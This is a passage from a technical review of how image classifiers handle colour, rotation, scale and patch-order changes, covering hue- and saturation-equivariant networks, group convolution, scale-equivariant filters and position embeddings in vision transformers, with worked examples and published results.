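| Hue-equivariant, pooled over hue | 29.43% |
| Ordinary, greyscale images | 24.19% |

The equivariant network gained most on the rare classes. It could learn the shape of a 4 from the red examples and recognise a blue 4 with the same filters, whereas the ordinary network had to learn much of the shape again for each colour. Giving the rare classes more weight in training made no significant difference.

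The pooled network fails because of the accuracy ceiling for invariant classifiers. A red 4, a green 4 and a blue 4 form one orbit under hue shifts of 120° but have different labels. An invariant classifier can get at most one of the three right, so the ceiling on this balanced test set is 33.3 per cent. Converting the images to greyscale has the same effect if the network can't tell the three colours apart by their brightness. Colour jitter also hides the colour, and networks trained with it did no better than the pooled one.

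### When colour is only a clue

In a second experiment, biased ColorMNIST, the networks classified only the digit. Each of the ten digits had its own typical hue, 36° from the next, and the hue of each image varied around it with a standard deviation σ. At σ = 0 the colour alone was enough to identify the digit, and at the largest σ the colour was almost random. The networks trained on 1,000 images.

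The equivariant network beat the ordinary one at every σ, but from σ = 48° upwards the pooled version did better still. Lengyel and colleagues say this is because colour is no longer informative and only takes up capacity. However, at 48° about 95 per cent of a digit's images still fall within 94° of its typical hue, a range that covers roughly half the colour circle, so the hue can rule out some digits. Invariance therefore seems to start helping while colour is still weakly informative, at least with so few training images.

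Greyscale did worse than the other methods here, with 89.9 per cent accuracy at σ = 0 and 79.9 per cent at the largest σ. Its higher score at σ = 0 suggests that some colour information survived as differences in brightness. The pooled network keeps more colour information than greyscale does, because it ignores hue shifts of 120° and 240° but can still distinguish smaller differences.

### Flowers with shifted hues

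Lengyel and colleagues then trained ResNet-18s on Flowers-102 and tested them on the original photographs and on copies with hue shifts all round the colour circle. The equivariant networks used three hues and pooled over them at the end. The team also tested CIConv, an input layer designed to produce features that don't change with the lighting.

| Network | Original photographs | Average over hue shifts |
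|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% |
| CIConv | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| Hue-equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary, with jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| CIConv, with jitter | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| Hue-equivariant, with jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% |

Without jitter, the equivariant network was accurate near shifts of 0°, 120° and 240° but poor in between, so its average was low. Jitter improved accuracy between those shifts, and the equivariant network needed less of it than the ordinary one. CIConv with jitter did slightly better still on flowers, but it isn't a safe general choice, because on CIFAR-100 without jitter it scored only 38.8 per cent, against 71.3 for the ordinary network.

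Few flower classifiers will face photographs as severely shifted as these. Ordinary lamps don't turn leaves purple, and a large hue shift may remove the difference between two species. The first column is more relevant to an app that identifies flowers outdoors, and there the ordinary network was only 1.4 points behind the equivariant one before jitter.

Jitter helped on flowers here but hurt in self-supervised learning. One likely reason is that a supervised network trains on the species labels, so it can learn to keep whatever colour cues still separate the species. A self-supervised network has no labels from which to learn this. Even in supervised training, the effect of jitter depended on the dataset. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy on car models from 76.5 to 80.6 per cent but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 71.3 to 69.2 per cent.

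### Side effects of colour jitter

Colour jitter can also affect how well a network handles changes that have nothing to do with colour. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had people compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour or background, made the photograph different. For each factor, the team then calculated

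error ratio = error rate on photographs with that factor / error rate on all photographs

A ratio of 2 means that the network makes mistakes twice as often on those photographs as it does overall.

The team trained ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of colour jitter. The error ratio fell for photographs that had unusual colours, were dark or, unexpectedly, showed the object larger than usual. It rose for unusual poses, so the networks became less robust to pose relative to their overall accuracy.

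The effect on pose was small. The ratio stayed between about 0.78 and 0.82, so photographs with unusual poses remained easier than average. A higher ratio doesn't prove that the networks made more mistakes on them. If the overall error fell from 25 to 24 per cent while the error on unusual poses stayed at 19.5, the ratio would still rise from 0.78 to 0.81. The jitter also included greyscale conversion and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes was responsible.

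Kirichenko and colleagues included colour jitter in their tests of augmentation, and they recommend checking its effects class by class too.

### Saturation and brightness

Lighting and cameras change saturation (how vivid a colour is) and luminance (brightness) as well as hue, so Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette extended equivariance to both. They are harder to handle than hue because they have a minimum and a maximum. If a pixel's saturation is 0.8, adding 0.5 gives only 1, the maximum. Subtracting 0.5 then gives 0.5 instead of the original 0.8, so the shift isn't reversible and the equivariance is only approximate.

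Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, solve this by placing the values on a circle. In their method, a saturation s between 0 and 1 corresponds to an angle θ through

s = ½ + ½ sin θ

The network shifts θ, which can move round the circle indefinitely. This cut the average saturation equivariance error from 0.445 to about 0.000005. But shifting θ doesn't always make a picture more vivid. A step of 90° raises a saturation of 0.5 to 1 but lowers a saturation of 1 to 0.5. The equivariance is exact for this mathematical shift, which real lighting is unlikely to produce.

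The 2026 paper tested the method on six sets of photographs with reduced saturation. One of its equivariant versions had the lowest error on five sets, though the best version varied between datasets. On the sixth, Caltech-101, the augmentation method AugMix did better, with 35.5 per cent error against 40.0. The saturation-equivariant network also did worse than an ordinary ResNet on pet photographs with unaltered colours, getting 35.5 per cent wrong against 31.5.

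The lighting experiments in both papers trained networks on greyscale pictures of toys in medium light and tested them on pictures in dim and bright light. An ordinary ResNet-18 got 37.7 per cent wrong in dim light and 33.9 per cent in bright light. The best network in the 2026 paper reduced these errors to 11.1 and 24.3 per cent. It is less clear how much of this reduction comes from the circle, because the 2024 paper reports errors of 18.5 and 25.1 per cent for its three-level luminance network, while the 2026 paper lists 34.8 and 36.4 per cent for what appears to be the same design.

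### Stained tissue

Pathologists stain tissue with two dyes before they examine it. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) attributes differences in these colours to staining recipes, dye concentrations, batches and scanners. These differences carry little information about the disease, but the contrast between the dyes helps show the structure of the tissue, so a classifier shouldn't ignore colour entirely.

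Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from five hospitals. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette trained networks on images from three of the hospitals and tested them on another. The table combines their results with those of the 2026 paper. All the equivariant networks pool at the end.

| Network | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 28.9% |
| Hue-equivariant (Lengyel and colleagues) | 28.8% |
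| Saturation-equivariant (2024) | 16.1% |
| Saturation-equivariant (2026) | 12.1% |
| Luminance-equivariant (2026) | 21.9% |
| Hue- and saturation-equivariant (2026) | 21.0% |

Saturation equivariance more than halved the error in its 2026 version, whereas hue equivariance made almost no difference. The team's dataset statistics showed that the hospitals' images differed in saturation. Adding hue equivariance to saturation equivariance raised the error again, perhaps because the network had to be narrower to keep the same number of weights. A designer who assumed that stains varied mainly in hue would have chosen the wrong equivariance.

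Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that large pretrained pathology models can still give different outputs for the same tissue when different scanners digitise it.

Schoenpflug and colleagues measured the effect of staining on 306 classifiers that detect a genetic feature of bowel tumours. They simulated each change from the way dyes absorb light. For a pixel with intensity I under illumination I₀, the absorption is

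−log(I / I₀) ≈ amount of haematoxylin × its colour + amount of eosin × its colour

After separating the two dyes, the team changed either their amounts or their colours and put the image back together. The tissue's structure stayed the same, and the changes matched real staining conditions more closely than a uniform hue shift would.

The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The median change in AUC was less than 0.6 points in each of the four simulated conditions, but the worst drop was 7.8 points, when the two dyes had very similar colours. Accuracy on the original images was only weakly related to robustness, so a developer can't choose a robust model by its ordinary test score. Stronger staining often helped, and 127 of the classifiers did best under it, compared with 65 that did best on the original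 images.

A developer can train on the same tissue under several stains and scanners instead of specifying a colour transformation. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does this with a method called SPECTRA. Given a patch of tissue under one combination of stain and scanner, the network learns to pick out the matching patch under another combination from 900 candidates. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the network can't use those to find the match. The paper warns that standardising or jittering stain colours may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis.

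The team applied SPECTRA to seven pretrained models and measured robustness by looking at which images had similar features. They counted pairs with the same class from different hospitals (SO) and pairs with different classes from the same hospital (OS):

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

The index rose for every model, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team used the same index to decide when to stop training. In a separate test with stains and scanners that weren't used in training, but the same tissue locations, the share of patches correctly matched across stains rose from 56–83 per cent to 88–93 per cent. Average performance on 38 cancer classification tasks also improved for all seven models, but several became less well calibrated.

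## Should a classifier ignore size and orientation?

Whether a classifier should ignore orientation depends mostly on whether its images have a natural "up". Street scenes have one because of gravity, but microscope images of tissue don't. Ignoring size is riskier, because an object that looks small may be far away or may actually be small.

### Group convolution on the four quarter-turns

A convolutional filter that responds to vertical strokes misses horizontal ones, so an ordinary CNN has to learn a second filter for those. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) share one filter across orientations, much as colour-equivariant convolution shares one across hues. Their first layer rotates each learned filter by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and slides all four copies over the image, producing four feature maps (grids of responses).

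The example below uses a three-by-three-pixel image of a short vertical stroke, with rows 1 0 0, 1 0 0 and 0 0 0. A clockwise quarter-turn changes the rows to 0 1 1, 0 0 0 and 0 0 0. The filter covers two by two pixels and adds the two on its left. A slash separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

| Filter copy | Weights | Map for the original | Map for the turned image |
|---|---|---|---|
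| 0° | 1 0 / 1 0 | 2 0 / 1 0 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| 90° | 1 1 / 0 0 | 1 0 / 1 0 | 1 2 / 0 0 |
| 180° | 0 1 / 0 1 | 0 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 0 0 |
| 270° | 0 0 / 1 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 0 |

When the image turns, each map turns with it and moves down one row of the table, and the last map moves to the top. For example, 2 0 / 1 0 becomes 1 2 / 0 0. The layer is therefore equivariant to quarter-turns. For an image f and a filter ψ, it computes

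output(g) = Σ f(y) × ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over all pixels y

where g is a quarter-turn combined with a shift. If g is only a shift, this is ordinary convolution.

From the second layer on, each filter has four slices, one for each map it receives. To rotate a filter by a quarter turn, the network turns each slice and shifts it one place in the order, just as the maps turn and shift when the image rotates. A filter that has learned to recognise a T from its two strokes can then also detect a T lying on its side.

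The network pools to get an invariant answer. Taking the largest of the four values at each position gives 2 0 / 1 0 for the original and 1 2 / 0 0 for the turned image, a single map that still turns with the picture. Taking the maximum over positions as well gives 2 for both. Cohen and Welling recommend pooling over orientations only at the end, because later layers need the orientation of each part to detect whether the parts fit together. On rotated digits, this gave an error of 2.28 per cent, compared with 3.21 per cent for pooling over orientations after every layer.

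The extra copies make the network slower. A filter that reads four maps instead of one has four times as many weights, so Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters in each layer to keep the total number of weights about the same. Each layer still applies every filter in four orientations, which takes about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer.

### When "up" carries information

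Pathologists can put a tissue sample on a slide at any angle, so its orientation carries no information about disease. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) tested group convolution for detecting tumours in PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 128,000 | 87.6% |
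| Ordinary, trained on turned and mirrored copies | 128,000 | 88.1% |
| Equivariant to quarter-turns | 125,000 | 89.0% |
| Equivariant to quarter-turns and mirroring | 119,000 | 89.8% |
| The same, with fewer filters | 19,000 | 89.3% |

The smallest equivariant network beat both ordinary ones, though it had only about a seventh as many weights. The advantage was less certain when the team searched whole slides for tumours. With all the training slides, the equivariant network scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 81.7, but the uncertainty was about eight points in each direction. With an eighth of the slides, the gap grew to 5.3 points, but the uncertainty ranges still overlapped.

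Roads and ships in satellite images can point in any direction, but shadows may still indicate how an image is oriented, because they fall the same way in images taken at the same time of day with north at the top. A classifier that relies on those shadows could fail on images from another satellite.

In a street scene, the road is at the bottom and the sky at the top, and orientation helps distinguish an upright pedestrian from one who has fallen. Cameras tilt a little, so augmentation with small rotations makes sense, but full rotation invariance would discard useful information.

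Even so, the early layers of a street-scene classifier may benefit from rotation equivariance, because edges and corners occur at more angles than whole objects do. If the network keeps the four orientation maps separate until its final layer, that layer can still learn that the sky belongs at the top.

Cohen and Welling's results on CIFAR-10 support this. The objects in these photographs are mostly upright, yet equivariance to quarter-turns and mirroring reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45 to 6.46 per cent. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures and measured a drop from 13.10 to 8.06 per cent. The exact gain is uncertain, but both papers found a large one.

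More equivariance isn't always better, though. *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (2019) cites earlier work in which too many rotation-equivariant layers made a model worse on CIFAR-10. Similarly, Nordström and colleagues' hybrid, which dropped the symmetry halfway through the network, was slightly more accurate on upright photographs than the fully invariant version.

### Mirror images are a separate choice

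A designer can make a classifier invariant to rotation without making it invariant to mirroring. Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d", which no rotation of a flat picture can do. It also turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow and makes a scan of the left kidney look like one of the right. A system that reads text, road signs or medical scans may need to tolerate tilt and still tell left from right.

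For object photographs, mirror equivariance often helps. Cohen and Welling tested the two symmetries one after the other on a smaller CIFAR-10 network.

| Built-in symmetry | Error without augmentation | Error with flips and small shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.44% | 8.86% |
| Quarter-turns | 8.84% | 7.67% |
| Quarter-turns and mirroring | 7.59% | 7.04% |

Adding mirroring to quarter-turns lowered the error by 1.25 points without augmentation and by 0.63 points with it. The gain was probably smaller with augmentation because the network had already learned part of the symmetry from the flipped training images.

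Networks can often recognise mirrored photographs, as Lin and colleagues showed with pictures from Instagram. They use the term "visual chirality" for how much a collection of images differs from its mirrored copy. This is different from whether an individual object has mirror symmetry. A guitar is nearly symmetric, but most players hold its neck in the left hand, so a guitarist's pose can show that a photograph has been flipped.

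Faces contain similar clues. A network that Lin and colleagues trained on 70,000 portraits could tell original faces from mirrored ones with 81 per cent accuracy. On a different set of faces it reached only 60 per cent, so part of the first result may come from how the portraits were chosen, for example if the software that found the faces favoured one side. But the team also found plausible causes in the pictures themselves. Among people with a visible parting, about twice as many parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds of the people looked left.

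These findings show that mirrored photographs are less likely to occur than the originals, which violates the second assumption behind an invariance, but they don't show that mirroring changes the label. A mirrored face is still a face, so a face detector can safely train on flipped copies. A forensic program that looks for flipped photographs can't safely do so, because the augmentation would train it to ignore the signs of flipping.

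Some of that evidence comes from the image file. For a processing step J and mirroring T, Lin and colleagues check whether the order matters:

J(Tx) = T(Jx)

If the two sides differ, the processing can leave a trace that reveals the mirroring. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks, starting from the top left. If the width is a multiple of eight, mirroring moves whole blocks onto whole blocks. Otherwise, the incomplete block at the right edge ends up on the left, where compression never produces one.

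### Why equivariant networks are often inexact

The same problem affects subsampling layers, which also start at the top left. Suppose a layer takes the maximum of two neighbouring pixels, then moves two pixels along. From the row 3, 1, 2, 0, 5 it gets 3 and 2 and ignores the last pixel. From the reversed row 5, 0, 2, 1, 3 it gets 5 and 2, but an equivariant layer would get 2 and 3. Half-turns also reverse rows, so this layer breaks rotation equivariance even if all the convolutions around it are exactly equivariant.

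Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derive a simple rule to prevent this. If the input is i pixels wide, the window k pixels wide and the step s pixels long, every layer must satisfy

(i − k) mod s = 0

The last window ends exactly at the image's edge when the width minus the window size is divisible by the step. With a window of three and a step of two, a width of 33 works because 33 − 3 = 30 is even, but a width of 32 doesn't because 32 − 3 = 29 is odd. Researchers trained a small network that was supposed to be rotation-invariant to distinguish an image from the same image rotated by 90 degrees. It did this perfectly at 32 by 32 pixels but couldn't do it at 33 by 33.

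Standard ImageNet networks break the rule. A ResNet-18 usually takes images 224 pixels wide and halves the width five times, breaking the rule each time. With a 225-pixel input, the widths are 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and every step satisfies the rule.

Networks use this loophole in ordinary training. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 on ImageNet at the usual size and measured how far its features departed from equivariance. In the network's last stage, the error was higher after training than before. The same happened on PatchCamelyon, where orientation shouldn't matter.

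Whether the loophole is harmful depends on the data. The inexact networks did significantly worse than exact ones on orientations missing from the training data. On common benchmarks whose images don't have the network's symmetry, they matched or beat the exact ones because they could learn to relax the symmetry. A designer who wants that freedom can get it more deliberately by using a layer without the symmetry than by relying on an image size that happens to break it.

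*Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021) offers a remedy that works for any image size. Its subsampling layer keeps positions that depend on the content of the input, so they move when the image moves. The layer also passes on which positions it kept, so the information about position is preserved. Edixhoven and colleagues note that this requires extra computation.

Rotations by angles that aren't multiples of 90° add resampling errors, like those in Kvinge and colleagues' networks for 45° turns. *REViT* (2026) traces such errors to pixels that land between grid points, where the software has to estimate values from neighbouring pixels. According to *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025), a finer sampling grid for the filters reduces the error if the software blends neighbouring values, but not if it copies the nearest one.

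Researchers can also mistake this damage for a fault in the network. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) separates the two by measuring the error on the raw pixels, without the network. That error was exactly zero at quarter-turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at other angles. The network's error was about three times as large, but both errors disappeared on a finer grid of 113 by 113 pixels, so the paper attributes the whole effect to sampling. Rotation also leaves empty corners that reveal the angle, so Edixhoven and colleagues blacked out everything outside a central circle in both training and testing.

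### Why size differs from rotation

Four quarter-turns return a picture to its original orientation, but repeated enlargement never returns it to its original size. A network that handles different sizes therefore needs a smallest and a largest filter size. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) builds each filter from smooth functions that can be stretched to any size. The network applies the same learned filter at several sizes, each larger than the last by a fixed factor.

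Suppose the filter sizes are 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83, and an object produces the following responses.

| Filter size | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original object | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Object enlarged 1.41 times | New value | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The responses move one place to the right, as equivariance requires. But the 0.2 is lost from the end, and the first filter produces a value that the original responses don't determine. After three enlargements, the strongest response would be lost too. Scale equivariance therefore holds only within the chosen range and weakens near its ends.

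Shrinking a picture also destroys detail. Dropping every second pixel from a row of stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 leaves only 0, 0. Blurring the row first gives an even grey, which is a fairer summary, but enlarging the result cannot bring the stripes back. Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, therefore treat changes of size as a semigroup, a set of changes that can be combined but not necessarily undone. Their network handles only shrinking and works on a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image.

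The pixel grid causes further errors. Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders (2021), in *DISCO*, prove that scale equivariance can be exact on a grid only when the image shrinks by a whole-number factor. For a factor of two, the network inserts zeros between the filter's weights, so 1, 2, 1 becomes 1, 0, 2, 0, 1. For factors that aren't whole numbers, they choose the filter weights that minimise the error. The table compares the methods on MNIST-scale, a set of digits shrunk to between 30 and 100 per cent of their original size.

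| Network | Equivariance error | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with size augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | Not measured | 2.02% | 1.60% |
| Whole-number factors only (Worrall and Welling) | 0 | 1.97% | 1.57% |
| Stretched smooth filters (2019) | 0.107 | 1.68% | 1.42% |
| Optimised filters (2021) | 0.004 | 1.52% | 1.35% |

Exact scale equivariance isn't enough on its own. The network limited to whole-number scale factors had no equivariance error but barely beat the ordinary CNN, probably because factors of two are too coarse for digits whose size varies continuously. Augmentation helped every network, and the ordinary CNN with augmentation did better than the 2019 network without it.

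The benefit was larger on STL-10, a set of photographs with few training examples. The 2021 network misclassified 8.07 per cent of images and the ordinary network 11.48 per cent, but the 2021 network took five times as long to train. When the team used less accurate filters in the 2021 network, its equivariance error rose to 0.240 and its classification error to 8.63 per cent.

### When size is part of the answer

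The width of an object in a photograph is proportional to its true width divided by its distance from the camera. A volleyball is about five times as wide as a golf ball, so a golf ball one metre away looks as wide as a volleyball five metres away. If the distance varies, the classifier can't separate them by size alone and has to use other clues, such as the golf ball's dimples. If the camera is mounted above a conveyor belt, the distance is fixed, and size may be the easiest way to tell them apart.

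Size and orientation need separate decisions. A tumour classifier for microscope images can safely ignore how the tissue is turned, but it should take cell size into account because enlarged nuclei can be a sign of cancer. The magnification is known, so a nucleus that covers more pixels really is larger.

Equivariance keeps information about size and orientation available. In *Scale equivariance in CNNs with vector fields* (Marcos, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2018), networks estimated how much a digit had been enlarged or shrunk, and scale equivariance improved performance by over 20 per cent. The pooling step then determines what remains. In Sosnovik and colleagues' 2019 design, taking the maximum over filter sizes discards size but keeps position. Taking it over positions does the reverse, and a network ignores size completely only if it does both.

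### Matching the filter sizes to the data

A designer who builds in scale equivariance still has to choose the range of filter sizes. *Scale Learning in Scale-Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Basting, Bruintjes and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice by training networks on handwritten digits enlarged by random factors. Each network had three filter sizes, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest varied between networks. The best ratio grew with the range of digit sizes. When digit sizes varied eightfold, networks with a small ratio made many more mistakes on the largest digits.

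The team then let the network learn the range. For n filter sizes, with σ as the smallest, the sizes are

σ × R^(i / (n − 1)), for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

With σ = 2, R = 4 and n = 3, the scales are 2, 4 and 8. Training adjusts σ and R along with the filter weights. To keep R from falling below 1, the team writes it as 1 + γ² and trains γ.

| Range of digit sizes | Best fixed R | Error | Learned R | Error |
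|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.83 | 2.34 | 2.24% | 3.39 | 2.29% |
| 1 to 4.76 | 4.76 | 2.50% | 3.32 | 2.51% |
| 1 to 8 | 5.35 | 2.81% | 4.20 | 2.87% |

Learning the range came close to the best fixed setting without a search, but the learned ratios followed the data only loosely and depended on their starting values. On the widest range, starting R at 1.5 gave an error of 3.01 per cent, and starting it at 6 gave 2.75 per cent. A designer who can roughly estimate the sizes should therefore still use that estimate. On MNIST-scale, the method's error was 1.72 per cent, no better than the 1.68 per cent of the 2019 network with fixed sizes.

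Even the best settings made more errors as the range of sizes widened, which wouldn't happen if the networks were truly scale-equivariant. Basting and colleagues suspect that three filter sizes leave gaps when covering a wide range. More filter sizes should close the gaps but would require more computation.

Bruintjes concludes in *Learning with Spatial Biases in Vision Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft, that existing scale-equivariant models need tuning to the sizes in the data. A size range learned from the training set will suit deployment only if objects appear at similar sizes there. Moving a camera from two metres away to ten makes objects look five times smaller, which could put most of them outside the range.

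### Objects that change size separately

The methods so far resize the whole picture, but when a dog walks towards a camera, the dog grows and the background doesn't. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this local scaling, which doesn't form a group because a growing object can hide others and no later step can recover them.

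They approximate it with a stretch that never folds or tears the picture. Along an axis from 0 to 1, for example, such a stretch could move the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.7. Everything to the left of the midpoint then becomes 1.4 times as wide, and everything to the right shrinks to 0.6 times its original width. These stretches can be combined and undone, so they do form a group.

The team adds a small module to an existing network. The module estimates which stretch would bring the features into a standard form, applies it, and repeats the estimate until it stops changing. For classification, the network then uses the standardised features. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, it reverses the stretch afterwards so that the outlines fit the original picture.

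The module helped most when sizes varied widely. In one test, each image showed a three-digit number whose digits were resized separately, by factors from 0.4 to 2. A Swin network, a type of vision transformer, classified 94.3 per cent of the numbers correctly with augmentation alone and 96.9 per cent with the module.

For ImageNet, the team cut out the main object in each photograph, filled in the background and put the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. The module raised the Swin network's average accuracy only from 77.94 to 78.32 per cent. The gain was 0.65 points for the smallest objects and 0.31 points for objects at their original size, so part of the improvement was unrelated to resizing. Shrinking the object to 0.7 times its size still lowered accuracy by 4.6 points with the module, compared with 4.9 points without it.

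## Should a classifier ignore where things are and how the parts are arranged?

Ignoring how the parts of a picture are arranged is a much stronger requirement than ignoring position. A shift moves everything together, so a cup that moves to the left keeps its handle, but a permutation moves the parts separately and can separate the handle from the cup. A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 patches. If the picture wraps around at its edges, only 196 arrangements of these patches are shifts of the original, while the number of all possible arrangements has 366 digits.

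### A transformer without position embeddings

A vision transformer ignores the order of its patches unless the designer prevents it. Its attention layers update every patch with a weighted sum of all the patches, and the weights depend only on what the patches contain.

The table shows this for a picture of four patches, each reduced to a single number. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row. To keep the arithmetic short, the weight between two patches is the product of their numbers, without the normalisation that a real transformer applies. The first patch, 1, becomes 1 × (1² + 2² + 0² + 3²) = 14.

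| | Patches | After attention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 2 / 0 3 | 14 28 / 0 42 | 21 |
| Shuffled | 3 1 / 0 2 | 42 14 / 0 28 | 21 |
| Original, with position embeddings | 1 3 / 2 6 | 50 150 / 100 300 | 150 |
| Shuffled, with position embeddings | 3 2 / 2 5 | 126 84 / 84 210 | 126 |

In the first two rows, shuffling the patches shuffles the outputs in the same way, so attention is equivariant to permutations. The transformer's other layers process each patch separately and preserve this property. Averaging at the end removes the order, so the pooled output is 21 in both cases. A class token, which gathers information from all the patches, also loses the order.

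Each place in the grid has a position embedding, a list of numbers that the network adds to the patch there. In the example, the embeddings are 0 1 / 2 3, so a patch with the value 3 stays 3 in the top left corner but becomes 6 in the bottom right. The two pictures now have different averages. Rotary position embeddings, a newer type, instead rotate the numbers from which attention computes its weights. The angles depend on the row and column, so the weight between two patches also depends on how far apart they are.

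A transformer without position embeddings is invariant only to the order of whole patches. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that it still depends on the order of the pixels inside each patch.

### When order carries no meaning

A laser scanner describes an object as a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates each. Reordering the list doesn't change the object, so a classifier should ignore the order. This loses no information about the object, because each point's coordinates already give its position.

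Two eyes, a nose and a mouth form a face only in the right arrangement. A classifier that receives these four patches without their positions can't tell a face from a jumble of its parts. With position embeddings, a transformer still ignores the order of its input list, but each entry encodes both what a patch shows and where it is in the image.

If jumbled faces never occur in use, the parts alone may be enough to recognise a face. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this approach with BagNet, a network that scores small windows of a photograph for each class and averages the scores, ignoring the windows' positions. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel windows the figure was 80.5 per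 cent, about the same as for AlexNet, the CNN that made deep learning popular in 2012.

BagNet often identifies the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. A picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because its score doesn't depend on whether the wheels are attached to a frame.

### What happens when researchers shuffle the patches

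In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into a grid, shuffled the pieces and showed the shuffled pictures to 20 people and 12 networks. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the people and four of the networks kept.

| | 3 × 3 pieces | 6 × 6 pieces |
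|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Vision transformer trained on images and captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the large gap between them comes from training. The pieces in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than BagNet's windows. Pieces that size contain enough information to classify most photographs, but a network trained on whole photographs doesn't necessarily use it that way. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these may affect a network independently of the lost arrangement.

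Shuffling the pieces of an image hurt networks for satellite images less than networks for everyday photographs. Many satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, consist of repeated patterns that are still visible in a small piece.

Order matters even less when the task is to identify which text-to-image model produced a picture. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), networks trained and tested on pictures with shuffled patches were right 99.43 per cent of the time with 32-pixel patches and 92.49 per cent with 8-pixel patches. But shuffling can hurt performance on the related task of detecting AI-generated images. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) trained detectors on shuffled patches. A detector based on CLIP still performed well, while several other CNNs and transformers got worse or failed to learn.

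### Removing position before or after training

Estimates of how much vision transformers need position information differ widely, mainly because some researchers remove it before training and others afterwards. A network trained without position embeddings learns to manage without them. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, leaving them out lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.6 points. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) also found that a transformer without position embeddings performed reasonably well, and that it handled shuffled patches better than one with them.

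A network trained with position embeddings depends on them much more. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, found about 20 internal features in such networks that each respond to a band of rows or columns and together work like map coordinates. Moving these features between patches of the same image lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points, although the pixels stayed the same. In one case the network's answer changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. As a control, the team swapped the features with those at the same places in another image. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, which shows that the larger drop came from the wrong positions and not from the editing.

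*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) found that shuffling whole patches in the same way for every training and test image left a transformer's accuracy unchanged, because the network learned the new neighbours from the data. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, shuffling single pixels lowered accuracy by up to 25.2 points, even though that shuffle was also the same for every image. Each patch then contained pixels from all over the picture, so the network lost the local detail it starts from.

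### Why subsampling breaks shift invariance

CNNs are less invariant to shifts than they seem, partly because of subsampling, which changed the pooled maximum in the earlier five-pixel example. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of a layer that takes the maximum of each non-overlapping pair of neighbours. The layer turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel and wraps around, the layer returns 1, 1, 1, 1, so the average output doubles from 0.5 to 1.

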